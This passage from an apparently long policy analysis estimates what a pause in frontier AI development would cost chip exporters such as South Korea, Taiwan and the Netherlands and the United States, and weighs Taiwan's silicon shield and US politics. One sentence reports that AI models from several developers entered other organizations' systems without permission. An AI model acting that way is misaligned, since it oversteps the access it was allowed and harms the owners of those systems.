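A pause could reverse all this. With fewer orders for high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK hynix would return some production lines to ordinary memory, and its price would fall for every customer. South Korea would then earn less even on chips for phones and laptops. Phone makers and their customers would gain most of what South Korea lost, so the world as a whole would lose far less than South Korea would.

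A fall in chip prices would barely show up in real GDP growth, the figure governments usually quote, because real GDP counts how many chips a country makes and largely ignores what they sell for. *Semiconductor exports riding AI boom could lift South Korea's growth rate* (Kim, 2026) reports a June estimate by the budget office of South Korea's parliament that the chip boom could add 0.8 percentage points to real growth this year but 6.6 points to nominal growth, which includes price changes. KDI data show that real gross domestic income, which measures what a country's output can buy, rose 15.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from 566.3 trillion to 654.5 trillion won, while real GDP grew 3.7 percent. If memory prices fell back, South Koreans could lose much of that extra purchasing power even with every factory running at full capacity.

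In October the Bank of Korea told a member of parliament that slower AI spending by big US technology companies could reduce South Korea's chip exports in 2027 by $50 billion to $100 billion and lower growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The scenario assumed a 10 percent fall in chip prices, according to 中新经纬's *韩国央行紧急警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. South Korea exported $1.05 trillion of goods in eleven months, and exports equal about half of its economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). That implies a GDP of roughly $2.3 trillion, so the lost exports would be worth about 2 to 4 percent of GDP, several times the estimated loss of growth.

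A harsher scenario followed in November, combining delayed AI investment, tighter finance and more Chinese memory production. *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러* (홍, 2026) reports that memory prices would then be 15 percent below the main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent below it in 2028. Growth would be 3.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent in 2027 and 2.1 percent instead of 3.0 percent in 2028, leaving real output about 1.6 percent smaller than in the main forecast. The loss of income would be larger. If South Korea's memory exports were worth 20 percent of GDP and their price halved, the country would earn 10 percent of GDP less from the same number of chips.

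### Order books and the Dutch economy

A pause would hurt ASML later than the memory makers because customers order lithography machines long before they need them. ASML reported sales of about €32.7 billion for 2025 and ended the year with about €38.8 billion in unfilled orders. That backlog could in principle sustain the same rate of sales for about 14 months if new orders stopped, or for more than two years if they fell by half. But customers would probably ask to delay or cancel some deliveries, so sales would fall sooner than these figures suggest.

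Once the backlog of orders ran out, sales of lithography machines could fall steeply, because chip makers buy them mainly to expand or to move to more advanced chips. A chip maker whose sales stop growing still needs silicon and chemicals every week, but it may need very few new machines.

For the Netherlands as a whole, though, the amounts are modest. ASML's 2025 sales equaled a little under 3 percent of Dutch GDP and about 4 percent of goods exports. Roughly half of its 44,000 or so employees were in the Netherlands, which has nearly 10 million workers. Its worldwide income tax was around €2 billion, which would be less than half a percent of Dutch tax revenue even if the Dutch treasury had received all of it. If half of ASML's sales income stays in the country and a strict halt removes 28 percent of demand, the Netherlands would lose about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. The boom of 2026 has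 probably raised all these figures. The region around Eindhoven, where ASML and many of its suppliers are based, would be hit much harder than the country as a whole.

Asian suppliers have some of the same protection. Kim reports that memory makers increasingly sign supply agreements of one to three years or more, and that they agree production plans for high-bandwidth memory with the customer at the design stage. Many of Taiwan's export orders for the first half of 2027 are already in place, according to EconoTimes. These contracts would delay the loss unless a treaty gave buyers legal grounds to cancel. Makers of custom memory are more exposed because they cannot easily sell chips designed for one customer to another.

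### Low and high estimates for Taiwan and South Korea

The formula L = x · v · f · d needs separate values of x (AI hardware exports / GDP) and v (the domestic value-added share) for each country.

Taiwan's x lies between 0.30 and 0.45 if AI hardware makes up 40 to 60 percent of its goods exports, which would equal about 75 percent of GDP in 2026. That 75 percent is derived from growth forecasts, using the fact that a component's contribution to GDP growth equals its own growth rate times its share of GDP the year before. Earlier in 2026, CBC, Taiwan's central bank, forecast that exports would grow by 12.85 percent and contribute 9.43 percentage points to growth, which implies that exports of goods and services equaled 9.43 / 12.85, or 73 percent, of GDP in 2025. The statistics agency now expects real exports to grow by 23.96 percent in 2026, much faster than the economy, which would raise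 the share to about 80 percent, or about 75 percent without services.

The same table gives a minimum for the average v. Exports equaled about 73 percent of GDP and imports about 54 percent. Even if Taiwan had used all its imports to make exports, it would have kept 19 of every 73 dollars of export revenue, or 26 percent. Taiwanese people also consume some of the imports, so the true average is higher. AI servers are probably below the average because their price includes Korean memory and Nvidia's profit on the processors, while TSMC's chips are well above it. The estimates use v = 0.35 and v = 0.50.

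South Korea's exports equal about half of GDP, and chips make up about half of exports, so chip exports equal around 25 percent of GDP. The low case assumes that half of these chip exports depend on AI. The high case assumes that all of them do, because AI demand has also raised the price of ordinary memory. The supply-chain map shows that the Korean chip industry added 125.3 trillion won of value on 210.8 trillion won of output in 2024, so v, the value-added share of output, was 0.59. That share must have risen since, because prices have gone up faster than costs, so the high case uses 0.70.

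The table uses the same values of f and d for both countries. In the low case, which resembles a negotiated slowdown, f and d are each 20 percent. In the high case, which resembles a strict halt, f is 40 percent and d is 70 percent. The last row replaces f · d with the two-thirds fall in purchases from the earlier example in which inference doubled and companies reused idle training chips.

| | Taiwan, low | Taiwan, high | South Korea, low | South Korea, high |
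|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (AI hardware exports / GDP) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| v (domestic value-added share) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| f (frontier share of demand) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| d (share of frontier demand removed) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Yearly loss, L | 0.4% of GDP | 6.3% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP | 4.9% of GDP |
| First-year loss if purchases fall by two thirds | 7% of GDP | 15% of GDP | 5% of GDP | 12% of GDP |

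Korean national accounts offer a rough check on the table's range for South Korea. Makers of computers, electronics and optical equipment, including chips, produced 20.7 percent of nominal GDP in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 7.5 percent in 2022–2025, according to 이 (2026), in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*. The increase of 13.2 points is a crude measure of what the AI boom has added, and it falls near the middle of the table's range for x · v, which is 7 to 17.5 percent of GDP.

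The estimated losses for Taiwan and South Korea are closer than their export totals would suggest, because Taiwan exports more hardware relative to its economy but keeps less of the price. The loss depends far more on the design of the pause than on which of the two economies bears it. Moving f and d from their low to their high values multiplies the loss by seven, while the uncertainty about x and v together only roughly doubles it. The table leaves out the fall in memory prices, so South Korea's loss in the high case is probably greater than 4.9 percent.

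### Could inference fill the gap?

Chip makers would lose little if customers who stopped buying chips for training bought them for inference instead. There is some evidence that this could happen. The Bank of Korea judged in July that chips were in short supply and that factories were slow to expand, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026). Taiwan's statistics agency still sees demand for AI equipment exceeding supply. Inference also uses a lot of memory, because a server has to hold the model's parameters and the user's conversation while it produces an answer.

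However, inference would have to grow very fast. In the earlier example, companies buy 120 chips a year without a pause. If development stops and the 80 chips that survive the year all do inference, chip makers can still sell 120 only if inference occupies 200 chips by the end of the year. That is 3.3 times the 60 it started with. If inspectors sealed the idle chips, inference would still have to grow 2.8-fold. Inference could conceivably grow that fast, but a pause would remove one cause of growth, because better models give people new reasons to use AI.

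The present chip shortage would soften the effect of a pause, but it would protect the number of chips sold much better than their price. Suppose factories can make 100 chips while customers want 130. A pause that removes 30 orders leaves the factories as busy as before, but customers stop bidding against one another and the price drops. The shortage would therefore protect Taiwan, where rising output accounts for much of the boom, better than South Korea, where higher prices seem to account for most of it. South Korea's nominal GDP grew by 21.9 percent in the first half of 2026, while its central bank expects real growth of just 3.9 percent for the year.

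### What if the boom ends anyway?

A pause would cost these countries the difference between what they would earn without it and what they would earn with it. That difference is smaller if AI spending is about to slow on its own. The Bank of Korea predicted in September that growth in AI investment would peak before the end of the year. The research firm Gartner expects growth in AI infrastructure spending to slow from 61 percent in 2026 to 19 percent by 2028, IntelliNews reports.

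A possible crash lowers the expected cost of a halt. Suppose a strict halt would cost South Korea 4.9 percent of GDP, and there is a one-in-three chance that a crash would have removed the same income anyway. The expected cost of the halt is two thirds of 4.9 percent, or about 3.3 percent of GDP.

A pause would cut chip purchases less if growth had already slowed gradually. In the same example, a complete halt to growth cuts purchases from 120 chips to 20. If the stock were growing by only 20 percent, companies would be buying 40 chips, and the same halt would cut purchases by half. A pause in 2028 might therefore cost chip exporters less than one in 2027, provided they had not built too many new factories in the meantime.

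But official forecasts show slower growth rather than a crash. The Bank of Korea has raised its forecast for 2027 twice since May. In its downturn scenario, South Korea would still export about $900 billion of goods in 2028, partly because the bank expects long-term demand for AI to limit the fall. A long pause would weaken that demand. Voters would probably also blame the treaty for the whole loss, including the part that would have happened without it.

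### Official positions

It is unclear how any of the seven governments would respond to an invitation to join a pause. Taiwan's statistics agency names wider US controls on AI exports and local opposition to data centers as risks to its forecast, but EconoTimes's list of those risks does not include an agreed pause. The Bank of Korea has modeled several ways the boom could falter, all of them commercial or financial. 홍 reports that the bank describes the spread of AI as an irreversible trend, but this is the bank's assumption about chip demand, not the government's position on a treaty.

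South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said in December that the government would look for new sources of growth outside semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). He was responding to the risk of volatile prices and growing protectionism, but the policy would also make a pause easier to bear.

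## Would lower demand for AI chips make Taiwan less safe?

Many people in Taiwan believe the world's need for their chips helps protect them from a Chinese attack. If they are right, a pause could reduce Taiwan's security as well as its export income. The loss of protection would probably be small, because phones, laptops and existing AI services would still need Taiwan's chips. A pause might even make Taiwan safer, since a race to build superintelligence could give China an extra reason to attack.

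### Addison's argument

The journalist Craig Addison named this belief the silicon shield. *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000) argued that a Chinese attack on Taiwan, then the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware, would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of US, Japanese and European technology companies. Addison said this made it "highly probable" that the United States would defend the island. He compared such a war with the Gulf War, which he thought was fought more over Kuwait's oil than to protect Kuwait.

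According to Hsieh (2019), a book that followed in 2001 also argued that China would hurt its own economy by attacking Taiwan. Asia Times treats this argument as the updated version of the theory and estimates that China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan. Taiwan's protection could therefore come from China's need for its chips or from America's, and a pause would affect those needs differently.

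China's need for Taiwan's chips can deter an attack only if China can't get those chips elsewhere and a war would stop the supply. China's leaders must also care enough about the loss to postpone a goal they value highly. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) points out that US export controls have already removed much of this dependence for AI chips by gradually closing China's access to the most powerful processors. China would lose little if a war stopped production of chips it already can't buy. It still buys Taiwanese chips for other products, and a pause would not affect that trade.

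America's need for Taiwan's chips can protect the island only if the United States has no other source of them. The president must also believe that fighting could save the plants, and that saving them is worth a war with a nuclear power. The comparison with Kuwait is weak here because a wrecked chip plant could take years to rebuild. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, but the oil was still in the ground and crews put out the fires within the year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists parties that might sabotage the plants in a war, including Taiwan's government, TSMC employees, US forces and China. If the plants are unlikely to survive, the United States has a strong reason to prevent a war but a much weaker reason to join one that has already begun.

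### Doubts about the shield

Chinese leaders may care more about sovereignty than about chips. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, similarly objected in 2022 that China does not behave in ways that look rational to people in democracies, according to Wikipedia's article *Silicon shield*. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick take the chip question seriously, but they also expect politics to matter most, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on eventually taking Taiwan. Leaders do sometimes accept this kind of economic loss, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the risk of losing its largest gas market.

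Chips may not be the main reason the United States supports Taiwan. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth and notes that Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made advanced chips. Addison's own example supports this objection, since the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when Taiwan mattered far less to the technology industry than it does now. If chips are not the main reason, losing some AI orders would do little to weaken US support.

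Some Americans, including Goldstein (2026) in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argue that guarding TSMC's plants cannot justify US military intervention. Goldstein also warns that the company's US investments may come to look like a bribe.

Taiwan's government still argues that the United States needs Taiwan to beat China in AI, as its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in November. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) quotes the State Department's reply. The quoted remarks praise Taiwan's democracy and welcome TSMC's money but contain no promise about defense. A pause would weaken Lin's case in Washington, because Taiwan could no longer present itself as the partner America needs to win the race.

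### TSMC's plants abroad

The shield also weakens as TSMC builds plants in other countries. On December 4, TSMC broke ground on its fifth US chip plant and promised $100 billion for its US operations, on top of an earlier $265 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The site near Phoenix, Arizona, is due to have 12 plants and a research center. It will eventually use A14, TSMC's next generation of chip technology.

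Most of this capacity does not exist yet. The first Arizona plant has been in high-volume production since late 2024. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's October earnings call that the second should follow in the third quarter of 2027. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, about 70 percent of the total, and five or six abroad. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government also wants the best technology to stay there.

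Even the Arizona chips depend on Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that these chips would have to be sent to Taiwan until Arizona had its own packaging plants. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent before 2030. TrendForce reports that TSMC was still seeking a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant in early 2026.

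A pause could slow this move abroad. TSMC set no timetable for its previous $100 billion pledge, in July, and said market demand would determine the pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. If orders fell, the United States might need fewer Taiwanese chips but have to wait longer for a substitute.

TSMC might instead finish the Arizona plants and cancel some in Taiwan to satisfy Washington, because Taiwanese companies' investments are part of a trade deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) puts the deal at $250 billion in direct investment and another $250 billion to bring more of the supply chain to the United States. Canceling plants in Taiwan would hurt the island's security more than delaying those in Arizona.

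### How much of the dependence comes from AI?

AI chips brought in at most 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That was the share from high-performance computing, TSMC (2026) reported, while smartphones brought in 22 percent, connected devices 5 percent and cars 4 percent. AI's share was smaller because the computing category also includes processors for desktops and laptops, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* notes.

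Even if all of that 66 percent came from AI, TSMC would keep most of its revenue in a pause. The low and high cases used earlier for Taiwan's economy remove 4 and 28 percent of AI hardware demand, or about 3 and 18 percent of TSMC's revenue. If AI chip purchases fell by two thirds in the first year, TSMC would lose 44 percent of its revenue. But TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44 percent in 2026. A 44 percent fall from that higher level would leave revenue about a fifth below its 2025 level (1.44 × 0.56 = 0.81), and the world depended heavily on Taiwan in 2025.

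Revenue is also a poor measure of how much customers need TSMC's chips. The shield depends on the damage they would suffer if the chips stopped coming. Phone makers would have few other places to buy their best processors. Cars account for little of TSMC's revenue, yet a shortage of cheap chips in 2021 idled car factories around the world. Weapons makers buy too few chips for TSMC to list them separately in its revenue breakdown, but one missing part can delay an expensive aircraft or missile.

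Much of the dependence on Taiwan for AI chips would remain during a long pause, because companies running today's models would still need TSMC to replace worn-out chips. A treaty that banned new AI chips altogether would end that need, so it would weaken the silicon shield far more than a limit on training would.

### Could an AI race make Taiwan a target?

The dependence that is supposed to protect Taiwan could also give China a reason to attack it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, and could even give China the lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that an attack would slow US AI less once the Arizona plants can meet more of America's needs, so China would have a reason to attack early if it feared losing the race.

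To attack for this reason, China would have to believe that US superintelligence was near and would leave China nearly powerless. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy research group IAPS, notes that China is unlikely to become that powerless if its AI stays almost as good as American AI. China would also have to believe that it could still stop the United States by cutting off new chips. The United States already has a huge stock of chips in its data centers, and these would keep running after an attack on Taiwan. If they were enough to build superintelligence, the attack would come too late to prevent it.

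Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one, which would be China's motive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless AI work. But they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. They also think a race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan is also an easier target than a data center in Texas, because it has no nuclear weapons and China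 already claims it.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a series of AI race games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In around a third of the most recent games, the need for compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan and led it to seize TSMC's plants. War games can show how such a seizure could happen, but not how likely it is. The players may also have given compute more weight than real leaders would, because the games were about an AI race.

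### Comparing the two effects

A simple model puts the two effects side by side. An attack looks worthwhile to China's leaders if:

B + G > W + K + q · U

B is the political value China's leaders expect from taking Taiwan, and G is the advantage they expect from cutting off US AI chips. W is the ordinary cost of the war, K is the cost to China of losing Taiwan's chips, q is the probability that the United States fights, and U is the cost to China if it does. The silicon shield consists of K and any increase in q due to chips. The numbers in the table are invented.

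| | AI boom, no fear of losing a race | AI race | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political value, B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gain from cutting off US AI chips, G | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ordinary cost of war, W | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of losing Taiwan's chips, K | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Expected cost of US intervention, q · U | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Costs minus gains | 20 | 5 | 13 |

In this example, the pause weakens the shield by 7 points but removes a 15-point reason to attack. Taiwan is safer than it would be in the race, though less safe than in a boom that didn't frighten anyone. If Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, G is already close to zero and the pause only makes Taiwan less safe. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think it is debatable whether Xi Jinping expects human-level AI soon, so either case is possible.

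A pause would keep China's incentive to attack Taiwan low only while China trusted the pause. If China expected the United States to restart with better chips on a known date, the incentive would return as that date approached. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) concludes that the danger of conflict makes mutual restraint the best choice for every state involved, but restraint that looks temporary or one-sided would not remove the danger.

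### What Taiwan could ask for

An explicit US promise to defend Taiwan would be the most valuable concession and probably the hardest to get. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and a new one would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. A president's promise would be easier to get but might not outlast the presidency. Joe Biden said he was willing to use force to defend Taiwan, and Donald Trump went back to leaving the question open. A global pause also needs China's agreement, and China would almost certainly refuse to sign one with a US guarantee for Taiwan attached. Even Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on chip supply chains with 25 signatories, lists Taiwan only as a "Non-Signatory Participant", China Money Network reports.

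Taiwan could ask China to promise not to use force during the pause. China considers Taiwan an internal matter and could break the promise at any time, but monitoring would give it some reason not to. If inspectors were counting AI chips at TSMC's plants, an attack would end the checks at the world's most important source of those chips, and the United States would probably assume that the AI race had resumed. How much this deterred China would depend on how much China valued the pause. Taiwan would also have to decide whether to let Chinese inspectors into its most valuable factories.

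Protecting demand for Taiwan's chips is more realistic. If a treaty capped the world's output of AI chips, Taiwan could ask for a fixed share of the permitted total, and US cloud companies could sign long-term contracts for replacement chips and pay part of the price in advance. But the US government would rather have those orders filled in Arizona. China might side with Taiwan, since it has little reason to want the permitted chips made in the US.

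Weapons that had already arrived would depend least on anyone's future promises. *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but said that too little spending on asymmetric defense would be a concern. Asymmetric defense means relatively cheap weapons, such as mobile missiles and sea mines, that can inflict serious losses on a larger invading force. China could demand an end to US arms sales to Taiwan as a condition of joining a pause. In 1982 the United States assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about those sales, and Taiwan would want that assurance repeated before talks on a pause began.

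## What would the United States give up?

Although the United States leads in frontier AI, a pause would probably cost it a much smaller share of its income than it would cost Taiwan or South Korea. If the data-center boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, US output would fall by roughly 0.6 percent, or $200 billion a year. Shareholders could also lose trillions of dollars. But President Trump's main stated reason for refusing a slowdown is that the United States could lose its lead over China.

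### How $840 billion of spending becomes 0.3 percent of GDP

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026). Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model, to estimate the effect of the boom's extra spending. He found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026.

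Imports explain most of the gap. GDP counts what a country produces, so when a company in Texas buys a $100 server from Taiwan, US investment rises by $100, net exports fall by $100 and GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that other countries supply close to 90 percent of the computers and 80 percent of the communications equipment, but only about 10 percent of the construction. Overall, 75 percent of the extra spending goes abroad.

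Furman also excludes spending that would have happened anyway by counting only the amount above the 2015–2022 trend. That amount is 1.3 percent of GDP, and a quarter of it is about 0.3 percent. Americans who earn this money spend some of it, which adds to GDP, while the higher interest rates that come with a boom reduce GDP. These effects seem to roughly cancel out.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects a much larger figure of $10.3 trillion in US AI investment between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railroads or highways during their booms. The projection assumes that companies finish 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt, and have started paying for more.

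Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of 3.63 percent of GDP counts the full cost of each project, including imported equipment. A typical 200-megawatt data center campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. If Furman's import shares for computers and construction apply, only about $2.9 billion, or 35 percent, stays in the United States. That would reduce the estimate to about 1.3 percent of GDP, before subtracting spending that would have happened without AI.

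| Measure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Projected total spending, yearly average for 2025–2032 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 3.6% |
| Total spending in 2026 (Furman) | 2.5% |
| Spending above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| Part of that extra spending that stays in the United States | 0.3% |
| Estimated effect on GDP | 0.3% |
| Estimated effect on GDP, including gains in share prices | 0.6% |

Other economists have reached similar results. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI-related investment raised demand in 2025 by much more than it raised GDP. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global estimated that US GDP was about 0.5 percent above its earlier trend in the second quarter of 2025. Their estimate also includes software and research, which probably have a smaller import share than servers.

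AI's share of growth looks more alarming. Furman calculated in Fortune (2025) that computing equipment and software made up only 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He guessed that without them, other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower.

The amount at stake will rise if the boom continues. In Furman's model, if spending keeps growing by another half a percent of GDP each year, the effect of construction and equipment alone will be about 0.7 percent of GDP by the end of 2028.

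### Wealth in AI shares

The stock market has helped the US economy about as much as the data centers have. According to Furman, seven companies account for two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. People who feel richer spend more, and this wealth effect makes up the other half of Furman's 0.6 percent.

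In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers a drop in share prices from 40 times company earnings to 30 times, which would cost households $10 trillion. If they cut their spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $200 billion a year, or about 0.65 percent of GDP. At 4 cents, the rate in the earlier example of a country with foreign AI shares, the fall would be twice as large. Bivens adds that the real effect might be smaller, partly because prices could take more than a year to fall.

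A loss of $10 trillion is about 30 percent of a year's GDP, and it would fall very unevenly. Federal Reserve data show that the richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of household-owned shares. Workers with retirement accounts would bear their own losses, but state and city pension funds promise fixed payments, so taxpayers might have to cover part of any shortfall.

Debt could make the fall from a pause worse than Furman's model implies. In the model, a bust is a boom in reverse, only faster, and it lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. Furman says this would be nothing like a recession, though he warns that one model can't settle the question. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that investment by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, which is more than the cash their businesses bring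 in. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, and the lenders depend on a few tenants continuing to pay. Bivens, however, wrote in an undated briefing that he saw little evidence of financial fragility so far.

### What would happen at once, and what would take years

Share prices would probably fall first, and then companies would cancel orders. The loss to the United States would depend heavily on which orders they canceled. Given Furman's import shares, a dollar of canceled construction costs the US economy about 90 cents, while a dollar of canceled servers costs it about 10 cents. A pause that let builders finish their sites but reduced chip purchases would therefore put most of the immediate loss on Asia.

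Americans would lose little productivity in the first year of a pause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on productivity and jobs have been small so far.

That would change in a long pause. Suppose models that nobody has trained yet would raise US income by 0.25 percent each year, half of what the IMF's managing director thinks AI as a whole could add to world growth. After one year, income would be 0.25 percent lower than it would have been without a pause. The gap would be 0.75 percent after three years, already more than the loss from the end of the boom, and about 2.5 percent after ten. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates to make up for lost spending, but it can't make up for lost productivity that way.

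### Relief for borrowers and electricity users

Some Americans would gain from a pause. Furman notes that the AI boom arrived when the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. The extra demand therefore raised interest rates, making it harder to build or buy a house. Commercial construction other than data centers and power, such as offices and factories, fell 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs. AI is surely not the only cause, but the builders of these projects would benefit from cheaper loans and less competition for electricians.

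Electricity users would gain too, though probably more slowly. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts of data centers would use as much as about 155 million households, which is more than the country has. A pause would avoid part of this growth, but existing data centers would keep running, so bills might rise more slowly instead of falling. If a utility had already built a power plant for a campus that never opened, its other customers might have to pay for it.

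### Does the leader have the most to lose?

In dollars, the United States would probably lose the most from a pause, because it has the best AI companies. The table compares Furman's 0.6 percent with the losses estimated earlier for Taiwan and South Korea under a strict halt.

| | Yearly loss | Share of GDP | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $200 billion | 0.6% | $600 |
| South Korea | $110 billion | 4.9% | $2,200 |
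| Taiwan | $80 billion | 6.3% | $3,400 |

The US row counts the whole boom and all the gains in AI shares as lost. A strict halt would cost less than that, because companies would still need data centers for inference. But the row leaves out a possible financial panic. Even if the true loss were three times as large, it would be under 2 percent of GDP, well below the other two.

Two omissions make the US loss look smaller than it is. A server from Taiwan counts as an import, but its price includes the profit that Nvidia, an American company, makes on the processors. American companies also expect to earn money worldwide from models they have not trained yet. A pause might delay that income, or it might protect the companies from new rivals, depending on whether it preserved the US lead.

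### Why relative power may matter more than money

Leaders may care less about either kind of economic loss than about how their country compares with its rivals. Military strength is relative, so a better cyberweapon is worth little if the other side has improved its defenses by just as much. The White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

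A small formula shows how this concern can override a good bargain. Let a be America's net gain from a pause, r its rival's net gain, and k the weight that American leaders put on the difference:

V = a + k(a − r)

A country accepts the pause if V is positive, where V is its own net gain plus k times the difference between its gain and the other country's. Suppose that the lower risk of an AI disaster is worth 5 to each country, and that the pause costs the United States 2 and China nothing. America's net gain is then 3 and China's is 5. If k is zero, V is 3 for the United States and it joins. If k is 2, V is 3 + 2 × (3 − 5) = −1 and it refuses, even though joining would have made it better off. If the pause also cost China 2, V would rise to 3 and the United States would join, although its own net gain would still be 3.

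Leaders have sensible reasons for a high k. No court can force China to keep an agreement, and a country can recover from a lost year of growth more easily than from military inferiority. But a high k also leads them to turn down protection from dangers that both countries share. Being ahead does not protect the United States from these dangers and may bring them sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

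### Trump's response and the White House Accord

On September 13, 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Associated Press). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details. The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, live at a conference and called the warnings "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

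Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that if the companies were frightened by their own models, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks is right that each company can act alone, but one that does may lose customers to the others.

Superville and Tang report that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted safety measures that would preserve the country's edge over China, and that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted action to slow development. Neither proposed specific steps.

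On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. Trump also used the occasion to back more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

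The accord does not limit training, but auditors who already know how to inspect a frontier company would be useful if a pause ever came. The administration has also shown that it can stop a model quickly. In June 2026 it used export control laws to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards, Garekar reports.

Trump's objection is strongest against a slowdown that binds only American companies. A verified pause that included China would answer part of that objection, but it would not satisfy a president who thinks one country will win the AI race and expects it to be the United States. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026), published on December 8, still describes him as rejecting a pause because it would help China.

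### Voters and data centers

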